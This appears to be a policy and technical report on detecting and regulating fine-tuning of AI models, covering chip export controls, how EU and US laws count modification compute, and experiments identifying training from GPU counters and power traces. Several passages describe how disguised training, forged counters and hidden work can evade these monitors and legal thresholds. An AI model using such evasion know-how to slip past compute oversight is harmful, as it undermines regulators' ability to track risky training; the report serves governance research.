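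AWS's *FFT*, Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, recommends full fine-tuning for developers who have a large, high-quality dataset and want to change a model's basic knowledge. A developer with a few thousand examples of the desired behaviour has little reason to pay for it. Full fine-tuning runs, which most need a big cluster, are thus a minority, and many of the developers who choose them could switch to an adapter if monitoring of clusters increased.

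### Whether the run needs a controlled chip

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, so a run that needs such chips might at least leave a trace in licence applications. The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and the main entry on its control list is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the criteria, which rest on two measures:

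- Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. A second category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Both categories exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

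The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several times changed which destinations require an export licence. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, removed a worldwide requirement that BIS had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need licences for three groups of countries, one of which includes China, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement also covers Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. Buyers inside the United States need no export licence.

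The table below compares some common chips against these criteria. The TPP figures for the H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, and the others are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Type | Memory | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Data-centre chip from 2017 | Up to 32 GB | 2,000 | Outside |
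| RTX 3090 | Gaming card | 24 GB | About 2,270 | Outside |
| RTX A6000 | Workstation card | 48 GB | About 2,480 | Outside |
| RTX 5090D | Gaming card for China | 32 GB | About 4,750 | Just outside |
| A100 | Data-centre chip from 2020 | Up to 80 GB | About 4,990 | Covered |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming card | 24 GB | About 5,280 | Covered, with a possible exception |
| Ascend 910C | Chinese data-centre chip | 128 GB | 12,032 | Above the limit, but made in China |
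| H100 | Data-centre chip | 80 GB | About 15,800 | Covered |
| H200 | Data-centre chip | 141 GB | 15,840 | Covered |

Chips outside the controls can handle a lot of adapter training. The RTX A6000 has as much memory as the card on which the QLoRA team trained a 65-billion-parameter model. Eight V100s hold 256 GB, enough to train an adapter on an uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model. Four RTX 3090s hold 96 GB, enough memory to replace the cards in the KTransformers test. Even run B is possible on these chips. Its 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, the same as 40 V100s, which would finish the run in about 12 hours at 20% utilisation.

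Manufacturers also design chips to fit under the limits. Nvidia made the China-specific RTX 5090D 29% slower at AI work than the standard RTX 5090 but left its other specifications almost unchanged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, for the same purpose. It has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, but its 96 GB of memory is more than an H100 has. Washington still blocked sales of the H20 for part of 2025.

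The H20 could combine low speed with large memory because neither TPP nor density counts memory capacity. A limit on speed makes sense for pre-training, where a slow chip adds months or years, but adaptation runs are short enough to tolerate slow chips as long as the model fits in memory. The control list includes high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind in AI accelerators, as a separate product under 3A090.c. But KTransformers kept about 95% of its data in ordinary server memory, which 3A090 does not cover. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that a server's main processor would need a licence if it exceeded the performance limits, so the controls could eventually cover that part of such a machine too.

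The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has begun to consider memory in one of its export rules. Since January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, including the H200. Applicants must also report how much memory is packaged with the chip, but the rule doesn't limit the amount.

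Chinese developers can also buy from Huawei, whose Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP. American exporters have no record of the Ascend chips that Chinese companies buy domestically. According to noze, KTransformers supports Ascend chips.

Renting computing power avoids the need to export a chip. Since 2009, BIS had held that its rules did not cover cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule now requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, but only above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Run B would use 2% of that threshold, and the 512 H800s that trained R1-Zero would also fall below it, at about 8.1 million.

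## How laws count compute spent on modifying a model

Export rules apply to the companies that sell and ship chips. Other laws apply to whoever trains a model, and may require that developer to notify a regulator or publish an assessment of the model's risks. Many of them use a compute threshold to decide who has to comply. When a developer starts with somebody else's model, the answer depends on how the law treats the compute already spent on it. Legislators and regulators have come up with three methods:

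- A relative rule compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model.
- A cumulative rule adds the two amounts and compares the total with a fixed threshold.
- A separate threshold applies to the modification alone.

The counting methods can produce different totals for a large modification. Suppose a lab trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a second company then trains it further with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, bringing the combined total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The second company's training would take about 14 million H100-hours and cost $41 million at the price used for run B.

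### Two early attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it did not mention fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) described how a developer could exploit this by training a model to just below the threshold, then fine-tuning it on general-purpose data until it was as capable as a model that would have needed reporting. It was unclear from the order whether the fine-tuning compute counted toward the threshold. The Commerce Department could have settled the question with more detailed technical conditions, but it had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

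In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the bill's main category was the "covered model", a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At the H100 price used here, that much compute would cost about $62 million, so fine-tuning that reached the FLOP threshold would also have passed the cost threshold.

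The bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already covered. In the example, the lab's model was trained with only 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the bill would not have counted the second company's run even though the total exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computing rather than on a system's actual risks.

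### A third of the original compute

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that places it on the EU market, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

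The act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap with a relative rule. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, one of two fixed figures applies:

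- a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, for any other general-purpose model

The 10<sup>23</sup> figure is the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. The Commission raised the minimum to this level after consulting on a draft, so summaries of the draft give a lower number.

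The Commission chose a relative rule because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. Under the 6ND rule, the original training took 6 × N × D operations, and full fine-tuning on D′ tokens takes 6 × N × D′. The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier exceeds the threshold when D′ is more than a third of D. For adapter training, under the 4ND rule, the threshold is half of D. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, the limits would be about 3.3 trillion tokens for full fine-tuning and 5 trillion for an adapter, compared with the 100 million tokens used in Run B.

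In the example, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> is 22% of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the second company would not become a provider. The lab would already have the full set of duties because its own model took well over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

If both runs were ten times smaller, neither company would have to notify the Commission on the compute tests alone. The lab's model, at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would be below the systemic-risk threshold. The second company's run would bring the total above the threshold, to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it would use only 22% as much compute as the original, which is less than one-third. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own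 initiative. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission adds that the high threshold excludes most fine-tuning. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier has the heavier duties that apply to such models.

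The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model. xAI could therefore use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and the Commission would not count the result as a new model. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer orders the run but the service usually keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the service was the modifier, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

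The legal total can also differ from the number of operations the chips perform. Developers need not count the operations used to recalculate activations, a memory-saving method described in the previous section. With this method, run A would take 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, but only 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> would count.

Distillation complicates the count further. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. In the Zhejiang University farming project, generating each token of training text with DeepSeek-R1 took about 74 billion operations, and training Qwen3-8B on that token once took at most 48 billion. Only the training operations would count. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also count the compute used to generate training examples, including discarded ones, unless the data is publicly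 accessible. In both cases, the compute that trained the stronger model is excluded. An inspector with perfect records of chip activity would still need to know what each calculation was for.

### Adding the modification to the original

California replaced SB 1047 with a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes the original training run and any compute the developer later spends on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to an earlier model.

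If one lab did both runs in the example, its total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> would clearly make the result a frontier model. For a single developer, that closes the loophole in Biden's order.

When two companies are involved, it matters which of them counts as a "frontier developer", because the legal duties fall on that person or company. A frontier developer is somebody who has trained a frontier model, and the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The lab used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the second company used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Under a literal reading, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer because neither passed the threshold alone.

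The same words determine whether the law applies to a company that uses little compute to modify a very large model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and adapts it with a run the size of run B. *More on SB 53*, a commentary published shortly before the bill passed, argues that the company would have no obligations because it has not used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP itself. A reader disputed this in a comment, pointing out that the count includes the original training run.

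The commentary's reading seems more likely. If a large model's training compute counted toward everyone who fine-tuned it, the phrase "the person has used" would have no effect. The legislature also mentions in its findings avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Still, the drafters could have removed the doubt with one sentence about modifications to other people's models.

If the reader's interpretation prevailed, a company's duties would depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and has to report critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. A bank that adapted a model could therefore face all of these duties, while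 a start-up that adapted the same model would face only the first two. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the act covers them.

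The original act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That would buy about 1.7 million H100-hours at the price used here, so the clause would not have covered small projects. The amendments removed the clause, and the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses only the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

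The amendments also deleted a requirement that is more relevant to small modifications. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to describe how they tested whether somebody could modify the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, but the amended list of what a developer's framework must contain has no equivalent. Such a test would have made the original developer consider runs like A and B in advance, without anybody having to detect them later.

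Developers may know little about what happens to a model after release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo on incidents that involve a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. Under the memo, the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. If the model's weights are open, the developer may not know who modified it.

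Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its sponsors said it targets a handful of companies, which suggests that it would not cover most small modifiers. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced another proposal in November, but only as an outline, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

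### How far runs A, B and C fall short

The table below shows how many times larger each run would have to be to reach the figures in these laws. The last row counts only the modifier's own compute.

| Rule | FLOP | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 104,000 times | 790 times | 260 times |
| EU fallback, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 million times | 79,000 times | 26,000 times |
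| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 94 million times | 710,000 times | 230,000 times |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | 310 million times | 2.4 million times | 780,000 times |

The lower EU fallback, 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, is the easiest threshold to reach. It is close to the lowest figure the one-third rule can produce, because general-purpose models normally take at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it in about two months, at a cost of around $69,000. Many companies could afford that, but few would have enough data. To use that much compute on an eight-billion-parameter model, a developer would have to fully fine-tune it on almost 700 billion tokens, counting repeats.

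Even DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used an estimated 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, only half of this fallback limit. An outsider who repeated the run could not use the fallback, because DeepSeek has published enough to estimate the original model's compute. The limit would instead be a third of that compute, about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is roughly 70 times what the run used.

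### Whether small modifications should count

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a compromise for the United States. Fine-tuning would count towards the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold only if it used more than 15% of the model's original training compute, whether in one run or several. In the two-company example, the second company's 22% would count, so the finished model would pass the threshold.

They derived the 15% from DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which measured how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. They estimated that this error varies randomly by about 1%, so they needed an improvement of about 2% to be 95% confident that it was real. In their version of the Chinchilla formula, the error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Reducing the error by 2% therefore requires multiplying compute by 0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup>, or 1.144. They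 rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15% to reduce false positives.

This calculation describes the smallest detectable benefit from more pre-training on general text. Fine-tuning uses selected data and can change a particular ability with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos include three families of models in their charts whose fine-tuning took less than 10% of their training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that fine-tuning can greatly affect performance on narrow tasks, and quote an example in which 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute was enough to improve performance drastically.

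Reinforcement learning has strengthened the objection. By the earlier estimate, R1-Zero's training used about 0.5% as much compute as pre-training, so a 15% rule would not have counted it, yet that training turned a base model into one that could reason through difficult mathematics.

There is a case for exempting people who modify models with little compute, whatever the exact percentage a law uses as its threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, sometimes less than 0.01%, and is too widespread for regulators to track. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, while fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost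 of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run at about $100 million, so 15% of that compute would cost about $15 million, which individuals, research centres and small organisations would rarely spend.

These are good reasons not to require a filing from everyone who trains an adapter, but they rest on cost and practicality. A small run can still greatly change what a model does, as the Korean military team's training did on defence questions. That project would have fallen below every threshold for significant modification discussed here. To cover dangerous small runs, a law would have to define them by their purpose or by what the finished model can do.

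### Developers do their own counting

All these rules depend on developers to report themselves. Under the EU guidelines, a provider estimates its own training compute, starting before the main run, and has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate within 30%, so a modifier that estimated 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would be below the lower fallback even if the true figure was 3.9 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot use these powers against a modifier that has not come forward until it learns that the modifier exists.

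California and New York rely on documents that developers write and publish or file. California also protects employees who report violations, which gives the state a source of information besides these documents. New York's original act had similar protections, but Cooley notes that the amendments removed them.

California's legislature recognised the problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes needed to the definitions in SB 53, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model or developer is covered. The legislature would then have to adopt any changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

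These rules don't require anyone who modifies a model below the thresholds to file a declaration. If a cloud company or a sensor on a chip detected run B, investigators would have no declaration to compare it with, and its absence would not suggest that anyone had broken the law.

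## Experiments on telling training from other work on a chip

To detect a run as small as run B, a monitor would have to recognise from a chip's behaviour that the chip was training a model. In 2026, two teams tested whether this is possible, one by reading the counters built into the chips and the other by clamping a probe around a chip's power cable. Both detectors recognised most training from a few seconds of data, including adapter training that nobody had tried to hide. These were controlled experiments in which the researchers had full access to the chip and always knew what it was doing.

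### The physical trace of training

Running a model takes only forward passes. Full fine-tuning adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so it uses roughly three times as much energy per token. Each training step ends with the optimiser update, in which the chip adjusts the parameters.

An outside observer cannot use that ratio directly, because a power meter does not count tokens. A chip that draws full power for an hour might have trained on a given amount of text or processed about three times that amount for users.

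How power draw changes over time is more informative. The matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimiser update involves little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, so power draw dips briefly. For an eight-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning needs 128 GB for the parameters, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and an H200 moves about 4.8 TB a second to or from its memory. Going through all that data once takes about 27 milliseconds, and the dip recurs at every training step.

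Adapter training leaves a fainter trace. Its backward pass uses only about as much energy as the forward pass, so adapter training takes twice as much energy per token as running the model, instead of three times. The update is also much shorter because it covers only the adapter. Updating the rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B involves processing about 11 GB of data, which takes just over 2 milliseconds. The rank-1 adapter involves 48 MB, which takes about a hundredth of a millisecond. Software delays make real updates longer than these minimums, but the updates are still a small part of each step.

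Running a model can also resemble training. Before a model writes an answer, it processes the whole prompt at once, and this large forward pass loads the chip much as training does. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, the amount of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory was within the range for training. A single snapshot of the chip is therefore not enough to identify training, so both teams built detectors that look for patterns over several seconds.

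### Reading the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips already have many counters that track their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: processor use, memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. They read the counters once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip but is too infrequent to pick out a 27-millisecond dip. Their detector therefore depends on slower patterns, such as how memory fills up at the start of a run and whether power draw rises and falls regularly.

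They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. In 867 of the runs the chip was training a model, and in 352 it was running a finished one. In the other 185 it was doing something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or simulating physics, or was idle.

Software cut the recordings into half-minute windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified each window as training or not. Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest only on runs it had not learned from.

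The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows that contained training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not (its false-positive rate). At that rate, each monitored chip that ran a chatbot all day would produce about 88 false flags in 2,880 half-minute windows.

This method also works for short runs. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, and Run A, which lasts only 80 minutes, provides 160 half-minute windows.

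Only 42 of the 1,404 runs were ordinary adapter training, so they had little effect on these percentages. If every run contributed the same number of windows, the forest could have missed more than a fifth of the adapter runs and still had a recall of 98.9%. Another of Rahman and Tajdari's results suggests that it did much better. After the forest was trained on data from all nine chip models, it correctly classified every new undisguised run. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% when they tested it on a kind of workload that was not in its training data.

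The detector also worked on new chips if it had been trained on a variety of others. After training on eight chip models, it scored at least 99.4% on the ninth. A version trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

Training was easiest to recognise when it used several chips, because the chips exchange data in regular patterns. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of such training, even when they had disguised it. They describe training on a single chip as "much less important", which makes sense if the aim is to find frontier models. For detecting fine-tuning, however, it is the more important case, because an adaptation run often fits on one chip, as run A does.

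### Clamping a probe around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, monitored a single H200 without using the chip's software. They put a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in the magnetic field around a wire, on the chip's power cable. The probe measured only changes in current, but it took about ten million readings a second, or about 270,000 during a 27-millisecond dip.

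They recorded 930 ordinary five-second traces from 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. For each language model, they made ten recordings of the finished model running, ten of full fine-tuning, ten of LoRA training and ten of training that processed several batches of text before each update. LoRA training therefore made up 170 of the 510 training traces, a far larger share than in Rahman and Tajdari's data.

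Another random forest sorted the traces into training, running a model and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on language models left out of its training data, whereas labelling every trace "training" would have been 55% accurate. The optimiser update made training especially easy to recognise. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower instrument might work almost as well.

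The recordings were simpler than real use in some respects. Every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a developer who processes a lot of text between updates could go more than five seconds without one. The recordings of finished models covered only the reading of prompts. This made the test harder, because reading a prompt is the part of running a model that most resembles training. But the recordings left out the writing of answers, which a chatbot does constantly.

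Neither team lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs. When a model is fine-tuned this way, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, so a detector would record long stretches of ordinary model use interrupted by updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

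Detection was weakest when the researchers disguised adapter training. The detection rate was 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments. In Gargiulo and Kulp's, it was between 48% and 88% until an added rule raised it to at least 98%.

### Checking a chip against a declaration

A detector that is accurate in one laboratory may not be as accurate on somebody else's workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from an H200. One, which had also been trained on examples of disguised training, labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the hidden training runs completely. Kimpson's instruments used a different sampling rate and filtering, which may explain some of the errors. An inspector could not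 have told from either detector which kind of error to expect.

Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of training. An inspector records the chip's current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, and software learns what the current looks like during that work. The software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, whether hidden or not. It also detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden in declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

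These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of Qwen3-8B. The declared work was also very simple and consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. When Kimpson left idling out of the initial recordings, the software signalled an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. In another check, software given brief recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An inspector must also witness the recordings, because the software would learn to accept any training that took place during them.

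An alarm from this system means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. The method also depends on a declaration, which the laws on modifying models do not require for a run like A or B, so an authority would need a new rule making chip owners declare all their work.

### Measuring a whole building

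A meter on the main power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it picks up a much weaker signal from a small run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using such a meter to detect large training runs by their rhythm. Chips training one model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall about once a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

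Small runs are part of the background in this simulation. The same kind of fine-tuning is present whether or not the main job is training, so Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for it. The main job accounts for 90% of the peak computing power, and four fine-tuning runs account for 1.25% each, about a hundred times the share that run B would use at an average site in Epoch AI's catalogue.

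The rhythm is even weaker when training runs on a single chip, because the chip doesn't exchange results with others. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. They also note that if a facility had permission to fine-tune models, the detector could pick up that work too, and would not show which run caused the signal or how large that run was.

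Measuring total energy use doesn't reliably reveal hidden work either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could go unnoticed if an inspector knew only the declared work and the power draw. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, none of which the inspector can see. They estimated from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the most the chip could do in that period using its declared number format. Giving the inspector much more information and letting them repeat the declared work lowered this to 5.9%.

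Even 5.9% leaves a lot of room for adaptation runs. If the same fraction applied to run B's 16 H100s, about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations could go unnoticed in a month, enough to repeat run B more than 50 times.

### Getting readings that the operator cannot falsify

Both main detectors require access to the machine and genuine readings. A cloud company has an advantage because it owns the machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a customer controls the software they run on a rented chip but not the hardware or the system underneath, so the customer cannot alter the counters. Every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 already has these counters, so a cloud company could start using this method without new hardware.

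It is harder to monitor a developer who owns the chips, because the software that reports the counters is under the developer's control. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that somebody with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would need three additional protections:

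- a way to read the counters that the operator cannot tamper with
- a cryptographic signature from the hardware on every reading, with safeguards against replaying old ones
- a secure start-up process that proves nobody has replaced the monitoring software

Kimpson and colleagues say that tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters and monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity do not yet exist.

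An external meter can partly check a chip's own power readings. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and found that, for ordinary workloads, each additional watt on the chip's counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. An inspector could use the same comparison to catch crude forgeries, but a wall meter also measures the power used by the rest of the computer and cannot verify the other eight counters.

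Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not depend on the operator's software, but somebody has to attach it and prevent the operator from interfering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably have to monitor continuously on site. Neither method is practical without the owner's cooperation if run A is done on a gaming card at home, and most monitoring proposals exclude consumer hardware anyway.

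Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that would work even if an inspector trusted neither the computer nor the chip. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long it takes to return a correct answer. The answer takes longer if the chip is also doing other work. One type of puzzle consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models. An otherwise idle H100 took about 2.3 seconds on average to solve such a puzzle, compared with 3.8 seconds while running a seven-billion-parameter model and 4.7 seconds while running a 72-billion-parameter one.

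A slow answer to a puzzle shows only that the chip is busy. The team tested the puzzles only while the chip ran finished models, so the results do not show whether training would look different. They also set no threshold for raising an alarm and reported no error rates.

Their other approach fills part of the chip's memory with random data and checks at unpredictable times that it is still there. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's ordinary memory to make room for a model, answering the check takes over 350 milliseconds longer. In the experiment, the data took up 60 GB of a 96 GB chip. The remaining 36 GB is more than enough to train an adapter on an uncompressed eight-billion-parameter model, whose frozen parameters take 16 GB. The check could therefore limit the size of a model on the chip but would not rule out run A.

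*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a check that depends less on sensors. The operator commits to records of the work, and trusted computers rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. This could distinguish training from running a model, but the operator would have to keep detailed records of everything the chips did.

### Whether the detector can stay secret

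Rahman and Tajdari got their 43% result in tests where the side trying to hide the training could study how the detector worked. They call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software.

Rival states might not need to steal the detector. Each government would probably insist on examining any software that could be used to accuse it of breaking an agreement, and on checking that the software was not also collecting secrets. If both sides have to approve the detector, both will know how it works, and the 43% result would be closer to the normal case than to a worst case.

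Inspectors could still keep some things secret, such as when they take readings and which chips they choose. They could also update the detector to recognise new disguises. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the detector recognised every disguise it had been trained on. But inspectors would have to discover a disguise before they could train the detector on it, and both governments would have to examine each update.

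Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured speed losses of 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model. This could strongly deter a developer whose training run takes months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make evasion uneconomic at the frontier. The slowdown matters much less for an adaptation run. With a 69% loss, run B would take about six hours instead of 1.8, and renting the chips would cost about $280 instead of $87.

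### Why the chip is training

Rahman and Tajdari's counters contain no information about the model's parameters, the training data or the purpose of the software, which they present as an advantage. A cloud company could monitor its customers' chips without reading their medical records or trade secrets. But without that information, the detector cannot distinguish permitted adaptation runs from forbidden ones.

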